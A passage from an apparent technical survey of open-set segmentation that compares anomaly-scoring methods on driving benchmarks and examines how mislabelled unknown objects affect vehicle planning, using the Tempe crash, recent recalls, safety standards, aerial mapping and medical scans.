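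A few classes account for much of this drop. LIDO's IoU for truck falls from 73.9% to 15.0%, which alone lowers the mIoU by about 3 points, while its IoU for building rises slightly. The truck IoU is still 74.0% in the validation scenes with unknown objects, so the low test result may come from a small number of difficult trucks.

LIDO's score drops another 18.01 points when it is allowed to answer "unknown". There are too few unknown points to explain much of this drop, so most of it must come from known points flagged as unknown. The drop varies widely by class. IoU falls from 68.2% to 38.8% for car, but only from 96.8% to 94.0% for building.

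False alarms also explain LIDO's overlap of 1.07% with the unknown objects. To catch 95% of the unknown points in the test scenes, it has to flag 32.7% of the known ones. Unknown points seem to make up about 0.3% of the scored points, because methods that flag nearly everything have an overlap of about that size. At these rates, fewer than 1% of the flagged points are unknown, so LIDO can find most of the unknown area and still have an overlap close to zero.

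Results on the validation scenes confirm that overlap depends heavily on how rare unknown points are. These scenes average 86 unknown points per frame, compared with 308 in the test scenes. LIDO's overlap on the validation scenes is only 0.31%, although its FPR95 is slightly better, at 30.1%.

#### The highest AP with an FPR95 of 100%

M4F3D with the RbA score, which flags points that every known class rejects, has the highest AP, at 12.57%, compared with 4.44% for LIDO. But M4F3D ranks some unknown points at or near the bottom, so its FPR95 is 100%, the same as LR's on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

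Such a method can be less useful in a car than one with a much lower AP. Suppose a scan has 1,000 unknown and 332,000 known points, and two methods rank them as follows:

- Method A ranks 120 unknown points above everything else, scatters 820 through the rest of the ranking and puts the last 60 at the very bottom. Its AP is about 12.5%, almost all of it from the first 120 points. Its FPR95 is 100%, because reaching 95% means including some of the points at the bottom.
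- Method B spreads all 1,000 unknown points evenly among the 110,000 highest-ranked known points. Its AP is only about 0.9%, but its FPR95 is about 31%.

Method A would be useful for collecting examples of unknown objects from recorded drives, where missing most of them is acceptable. A car that must detect nearly every obstacle would do better with method B, but even that is hardly practical because it flags almost a third of the known points as unknown.

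At the threshold from the validation scenes, M4F3D with RbA still has a mean open-IoU of 9.58%, whereas flagging every known point would give zero. This may be because many points share the lowest score. The rule flags only points above the threshold, so points exactly at it keep their known labels.

#### How far the results generalise

An anomaly score that works on one network can fail on another. The RbA score has an AUROC of 89.8% on P3Former but 45.4%, which is worse than chance, on M4F3D with camera images. Maximum softmax has an AUROC of 26.4% on P3Former, so unknown points usually get more confident labels than known ones. Adding camera images helps M4F3D on ordinary scenes but lowers its mIoU on the known classes in the test scenes, perhaps because the images change more with light and weather.

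DriveOSS doesn't show that camera methods would do equally badly. Laser scans are sparse, and the tested methods don't train on stand-ins or use the large image encoders that produced many of the best camera results. The test also has only 16 sequences, with two each for night, clouds, rain and snow. Choosing the threshold still requires labelled unknown objects in the validation scenes, which is more realistic than using the test labels but easier than choosing it without any examples.

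### New conditions and new classes

The DriveOSS test scenes differ from the ordinary scenes in both location and content, so it is unclear from them whether the false alarms come from new conditions or from the difficulty of recognising new classes. Laskar and colleagues' dataset allows a better comparison, because the researchers trained methods both on Cityscapes and on similar Indian streets without the unknown objects, then tested them on the same images.

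The table gives the best AP and the best FPR95 for each training set. The two values in a cell may come from different methods.

| Test | Trained on Indian streets: AP, FPR95 | Trained on Cityscapes: AP, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, single images | 79.2%, 3.0% | 56.4%, 50.7% |
| Whole scene, video frames | 45.2%, 24.7% | 37.2%, 66.0% |
| Road only, single images | 95.8%, 1.2% | 92.3%, 5.1% |
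| Road only, video frames | 83.1%, 10.1% | 84.3%, 10.8% |

Both columns use the same unknown objects, so the difference in results comes from the training streets. On whole scenes, training in the wrong place raises the best FPR95 for single images from 3.0% to 50.7%. It makes little difference on the road alone. The video frames are harder even for methods trained on Indian streets, but they also come from a different camera.

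The combined output shows a similar effect. With a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels, the best mean open-IoU on the single images is 68.4% after training on Indian streets and 34.2% after training on Cityscapes. Much of the drop in performance that seems to come from detecting new classes therefore comes from new conditions, which make ordinary parts of the scene look unfamiliar.

Other objects are hard to catch because they get scores as low as those of ordinary road or cars, as one would expect when a new class shares its features with a known one. After training on Cityscapes, UNO and RbA with stand-ins catch about 80% of the unknown pixels with a false-alarm rate of at most 15%. Lowering the threshold further finds almost nothing new until the methods flag a very large part of the known pixels. Laskar and colleagues inspected these low-scoring objects, which appear only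 at this point, and found that the methods had missed them partly or completely.

How much unknown objects lower accuracy depends on how many of them the threshold has to catch. On the single images, UNO has an mIoU of 68.1% on the known classes when it has no "unknown" option. With a threshold that limits false alarms and catches 79% of the unknown pixels, its mean open-IoU is 65.6%. With one that catches 95%, it drops to 12.0%. Raising recall from 79% to 95% therefore lowers the score far more than reaching 79% does. New conditions may also contribute to the drop, since the best method trained on Indian streets reaches 95% recall with only 3.0% false alarms.

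## What a wrong label does in a vehicle and in other uses

In an automated car, a label map passes through several steps before it affects the steering or the brakes. Free-space estimation works out where the car can drive. Tracking links sightings of the same object over time and measures its speed. Motion prediction estimates where each object will go, and planning chooses a path and a speed that avoid a collision. Some newer systems train one network to do all of this, which makes the steps harder to separate. How much harm a wrong label does depends on how much these steps rely on the class and on what other sensors the car has.

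### A sofa labelled as road

A label map contains no distances. One simple way to add them is to assume that the road is flat. If a camera is mounted at height $h$ and has a focal length of $F$ pixels, a point on the road that appears $y$ pixels below the horizon is at distance

$$d = \frac{F h}{y}$$

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sits 1.5 metres above the ground, the base of a sofa 30 metres away appears 50 pixels below the horizon, and the top of its back, 0.8 metres up, appears 23 pixels below it. If the model labels the whole sofa as road, the formula places the top at 64 metres. The free-space map then shows clear road from 30 to 64 metres, a stretch the sofa hides from the camera, and a planner that uses only this map would not brake.

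A wrong "road" label is easier to catch on an object taller than the camera. The object's upper part appears above the horizon, where flat road cannot be, so a simple check could reject the label. The sofa is lower than the camera, so this check would not catch the error.

### A sofa labelled as a truck

If the model labels the sofa "truck", the car will at least try not to hit it. But later steps may also treat the sofa as having the size and behaviour of a truck.

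Size matters most when a system estimates distance from a single camera. The sofa at 30 metres is 27 pixels tall. A truck 3.5 metres tall would look that small at 131 metres, so a system that relied on typical truck height would place the sofa more than 100 metres too far away. An estimate from typical truck width would be much closer, at about 38 metres, because the two-metre sofa is nearly as wide as a truck. Measuring the distance directly removes the error.

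The expected motion can also be wrong. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the sofa and travelling at 20 metres per second. It will reach the sofa in three seconds, but if the planner assumes that the "truck" is driving ahead at 10 metres per second, it will calculate six. Tracking should soon show that the object is stationary. Even then, the planner might treat it as a truck stopped in traffic and wait behind it for it to move.

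### Labels that keep changing

If the label switches between truck, wall and road from frame to frame, the object may vanish from the list of obstacles whenever the model labels it road. Some trackers also start a new track when the class changes, which discards the object's earlier positions.

Losing those positions makes the speed estimate much worse. Suppose each measured position has a typical error of 0.1 metres. Two positions taken 0.1 seconds apart give a speed with a typical error of 1.4 metres per second, which is about walking pace. If they are one second apart, the error is 0.14 metres per second. A tracker that restarts every few frames therefore can't reliably distinguish a person standing still from one walking into the road. This matters more for the deer than for the sofa, because the deer can move.

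### The Tempe crash

The best-documented example of changing classes is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The system performed object classification, not semantic segmentation. It combined lidar (a laser scanner), radar and cameras to find whole objects, and classified each as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The crash shows how unstable classifications can affect later steps, but it is not an example of a missing class, since the list included pedestrians.

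| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
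| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the class changed, the system ignored the object's tracking history when it predicted a new path. It also assigned goals based on class, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along that lane. The woman was crossing the lanes, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian. With a steady "pedestrian" label, the system could have predicted a crossing from her measured speed. It still would not have given her the goal of crossing there, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

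The delay used up most of the distance available for braking. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 metres per second. Stopping within a distance $d$ from speed $v$ requires a steady deceleration of $v^2/2d$, which here is only 2.7 m/s². By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system first recognised the danger, the recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres away and needed to decelerate at more than 8 m/s² to stop in time.

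Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². When a situation required harder braking, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it did this because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the system was not designed to brake as hard as it could to make the collision less severe. In this crash, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

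The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed to the crash. The software's changing classification of the object was therefore one of several failures. Uber later changed the software so that objects keep their tracking history when their class changes, and so that the car brakes as hard as the limit allows even if it can't avoid a collision.

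### Finding obstacles without naming them

The main reply to concerns about closed-set segmentation is that a car does not have to recognise a sofa to avoid it. Many vehicles also have sensors and software designed to detect solid objects of any kind.

Lidar measures the distance to whatever reflects its light. Software can estimate the ground surface from these measurements and mark anything that stands far enough above it as an obstacle. Stereo cameras can do something similar by comparing two views of the same scene. A detailed map helps distinguish a new object from permanent parts of the street, such as walls and kerbs.

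Many systems collect the measurements in an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability that each cell contains something solid. A common update rule is

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{old}} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{P(\text{occupied})}{1-P(\text{occupied})}$$

where $p$ is the probability of occupancy suggested by the latest measurement alone. A cell might start at 50%, for which $\ell$ is zero. If three independent scans each suggest 70%, the combined probability is 93%. The class doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation, so a sofa counts in the same way as a truck.

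This also makes a false "road" label less dangerous, as long as the planner gives the occupied cells priority over the label. If the software instead uses the label map to remove supposed false alarms from the grid, the wrong label can erase a correct detection.

#### Low and thin objects

Distance measurements are weakest for objects that barely rise above the road. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. Four or five rows of beams would hit a sofa 80 centimetres high, but a plank 10 centimetres high might fall between two rows. Small errors in the estimated ground surface can also hide the plank. Raising the minimum height that counts as an obstacle reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more low objects.

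A chain across a driveway is high enough to be an obstacle but too thin to produce many measurements. At 30 metres, a chain two centimetres thick covers only 0.04 degrees, so most beams pass above or below it.

Radar is not a complete backup in either case, because many driver-assistance systems discard radar returns from stationary objects. Otherwise, bridges and signs would set off too many false alarms.

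#### Systems that learn what counts as an obstacle

A system that uses only cameras has to infer solid objects from images. It can train an occupancy network, which predicts which parts of the surrounding space are filled without assigning them classes. The network can then detect a sofa without having a sofa class, but it learned the link between images and solid shapes from examples, which may not cover an unusual shape or material. Darkness, fog and glare also affect the camera images. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's camera-based driving system detects and responds to reduced visibility, which is a separate problem from objects missing from a class list.

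Many networks that process laser scans assign each point a class from a fixed list, as the methods in DriveOSS do. Like camera models, they can give an unknown object a known class, so using laser data does not guarantee that a system can detect objects without classifying them.

The Tempe crash shows that a vehicle must do more than detect an object. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The car had range sensors and a detailed map of the route, but its rules for predicting her movement still depended on the class it assigned to her.

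### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

Recent US recalls involve a wide range of unusual objects and situations. Manufacturers have to report safety defects to NHTSA, but they rarely explain what went wrong inside the software and often leave the cause blank.

#### Chains, gates and debris

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 driverless Waymo cars that could collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven such collisions, and Waymo provided information on nine more. Nobody was injured. The report attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, and lists the cause as "not reported". The barriers may have been missing from a class list or too thin to detect reliably, or the system may have detected them and planned the wrong response. Waymo had updated the software in all affected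 cars by the end of 2024, months before it filed the recall.

These barriers are part of a wider problem. A presentation by NHTSA (2026) lists debris, chains and cables, automatic gate arms and animals among the factors in 127 frontal crashes of vehicles with automated driving engaged. In one crash, a piece of debris became stuck in the wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on. The presentation describes what the cars hit, but not whether their software missed the object, mislabelled it or judged it safe to drive over.

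NHTSA also opened an investigation in May 2026 into Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA, the crashes involved changing lanes, or responding to other vehicles or to stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* describes "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This resembles the overconfidence of segmentation models, but the phrase refers to manoeuvres, so it isn't evidence that a model confidently mislabelled an unknown object.

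#### Floods, smoke and closed lanes

Other failures occurred after the car had detected the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car slowed but kept driving. A better class list might not have helped, because the system had already detected the water. Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where and when its cars could drive in weather that made flooding more likely.

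Smoke is harder to fit into a list of objects because it has no fixed outline and can hide whatever is behind it. In June 2026, a Zoox car entered an active fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox found no similar events, so the recall doesn't show how common the problem is.

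In a construction zone, a car can recognise every cone and still fail to recognise that the cones close a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes seven Waymo cars that drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. It says the system may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported two further recalls, one again over closed lanes and the other over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic.

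The 2025 and 2026 recall reports for Waymo and Zoox are better evidence that rare situations cause problems at several stages than that any particular label was wrong. None of the reports lists the closed-set assumption as a cause.

### What a planner can do with "unknown"

An "unknown" label is useful only if the planner responds to it sensibly. The Uber system had such a label, "other", but it treated every object with that label as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 3.5 metres in two and a half seconds, which is most of the width of a lane on the Tempe road. A pedestrian who is outside the car's path when the system checks can therefore be in it when the car arrives.

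A safer rule is to keep the measured motion even when the class is unknown. The planner can assume that the object will continue at its current speed and direction, then allow for a range of other movements that widens over time. That range needs sensible limits. If the planner assumed that any unknown object might suddenly run at 10 metres per second, the object could be anywhere within 20 metres after two seconds, and the car would have to stop for almost everything beside the road.

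#### Slowing before the object is certain

The planner also has to weigh a possible collision against unnecessary braking. In a simple model, braking has the lower expected cost when the probability $P$ that an obstacle is really there satisfies

$$P > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{hit}}}$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of braking for nothing and $C_{\text{hit}}$ is the cost of hitting the obstacle. If a collision costs 100 times as much, braking is worthwhile above a probability of about 1%. But a car that followed this rule could brake for dozens of false alarms before it met a real obstacle. Frequent hard braking also increases the risk that another vehicle hits it from behind.

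Gentle braking avoids some of this conflict. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second detects something uncertain 80 metres ahead and slows at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds while it collects more measurements. It covers 37 metres and slows to 17 metres per second. If the object turns out to be a sofa, braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in another 21 metres, with 22 metres to spare. If it was a false alarm, the car can return to its original speed at 1.5 m/s² and loses about 0.3 seconds. This works best when the first warning comes early, which is one reason to detect distant objects even if their class is unclear.

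It would also help the planner to have information on whether the car can safely drive over or through the object. A plastic bag and a concrete block may both be unknown, but swerving into another lane could make sense only for the block. An "unknown" label alone doesn't distinguish them, though height and movement provide some evidence. If a stationary object blocks the lane, a driverless car may have to stop and ask a remote operator for help.

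#### Regions rather than pixels

A planner responds to objects, not individual pixels, so a high pixel score doesn't guarantee useful output. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA trained with stand-ins has the highest AP on the obstacle track, 95.1%, but a region-based F1 score of only 57.4%. LR has a lower AP, 92.0%, but a much higher F1 score, 78.4%. Its regions match the actual obstacles better, which should make them easier to track. However, neither score is enough to choose a method for a car, because LR has an FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

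### What safety standards require

Safety standards address unknown objects mainly by having developers search for hazards, justify the remaining risk and monitor cars in use. They do not generally require a segmentation model to have an "unknown" output.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no component has broken. A model that labels a sofa as road is an example, because it may be working exactly as designed. The standard distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and safe from hazardous ones. Developers have to reduce both the known hazards and the remaining unknown ones to an acceptable level. If a test drive reveals that the model mislabels sofas, the hazard becomes known, but it remains a hazard until the developers change the system or restrict its use.

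Showing that the remaining unknown hazards are rare can take a lot of driving. If dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate of about $3/n$. A developer would need 300 million kilometres without an event to support a rate below one per 100 million kilometres with 95% confidence. The result applies only if the software and driving conditions stay comparable. Targeted tests with unusual objects can find problems much sooner, but they don't measure how often those objects appear on ordinary roads.

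ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it should set safety requirements for the AI component, check whether their data are suitable and monitor the component after release. For the sofa, this would mean documenting which objects the training data leave out and how the rest of the vehicle handles them. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is based on a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe). Its users should consider unknown hazards and update the argument when experience contradicts it. Neither document sets a minimum AP for finding unknown objects.

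UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane, is more specific about behaviour. It requires these systems to respond to an imminent collision, including one with an obstacle that appears suddenly. Its track tests include stationary cars, pedestrians and a blocked lane. A system can pass by stopping for an object without identifying it, but passing tests with a limited set of objects doesn't guarantee that it will stop for every object. Experts have since drafted a broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, which also relies on a safety case and on monitoring in use.

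These standards cannot ensure that a company acts on hazards it already knows about. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk.

### Aerial mapping

Errors in aerial maps are rarely as urgent as errors in a car's segmentation, because people can check a map before they use it. But closed-set models can repeat the same mistake across a whole region. Suppose a model has no class for solar farms and labels them as buildings. Each two-hectare farm then adds 20,000 square metres to the estimated built-up area. These errors add up over a larger region because they all raise the estimate, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

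In *Towards Open-Set Semantic Segmentation of Aerial Images*, da Silva, Nogueira and colleagues (2020) used images of Vaihingen, a German town, in which each pixel covers nine centimetres of ground. The dataset has five classes: street, building, grass, tree and car. They withheld one class at a time from training and included it in testing. Each time, the closed-set network mislabelled every pixel of the withheld class because it could assign only the classes it was trained on.

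They then marked a pixel as unknown if its maximum softmax score was below 0.7. Every withheld class had a lower error rate than before, but the threshold also flagged uncertain pixels along the borders between known classes. To remove these false alarms, they gave each unknown pixel the most common known label among its neighbours. Pixels with only unknown neighbours stayed unknown.

| Method | Overall accuracy |
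|---|---|
| Closed-set network | 55.84% |
| Threshold | 55.78% |
| Threshold and border correction | 57.51% |

The threshold's false alarms cancelled the gain in overall accuracy from finding unknown pixels. The border correction improved the results slightly, but it could also remove thin unknown objects, because all of their pixels may have known neighbours.

Shadows caused many of the remaining errors. The annotations label a shaded street as street, but the method often flagged it as unknown, another case in which new conditions look like new classes. The results are also somewhat favourable because da Silva and colleagues chose the threshold partly by its accuracy on unknown pixels.

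*Fully Convolutional Open Set Segmentation*, a later study by some of the same researchers, tested two alternatives on images of Vaihingen and Potsdam. The first adapts OpenMax, which adjusts the softmax probabilities to add an unknown class. It improved little or not at all on a simple softmax threshold and was orders of magnitude slower. The second, OpenPCS, reduces the network's features to fewer dimensions and measures how typical each pixel is of the known classes. It outperformed the threshold in almost all experiments and ran at close to real-time speed. This suggests that features can be better than softmax scores for finding missing classes in aerial images, although the tests withheld one of five familiar classes, which is much easier to control than whatever a new region contains.

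### Medical imaging

Segmentation models for medical scans often have a "background" class for everything outside the organs on their list. They can therefore label an unlisted structure, such as a cyst or a surgical implant, as background instead of as an organ.

Suppose a scan shows a 150-millilitre kidney and an adjoining 30-millilitre cyst. If the model labels the cyst as kidney, it overestimates the kidney's volume by 20%. If it labels the cyst as background, the volume is correct but the output contains no sign of the cyst. The first error matters more to a doctor who is tracking the kidney's size, while the second matters more to one who is relying on the software to flag abnormalities.

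A background class can also train the model to miss such structures. If annotators mark a cyst as background in a training scan, its pixels count toward the loss, unlike void pixels in Cityscapes, so training rewards the model for confidently labeling them as background. Checking for low confidence may then miss similar cysts in later scans. A doctor can still notice the cyst by comparing the outline with the original scan, but a program that receives only the kidney volume can't detect it.
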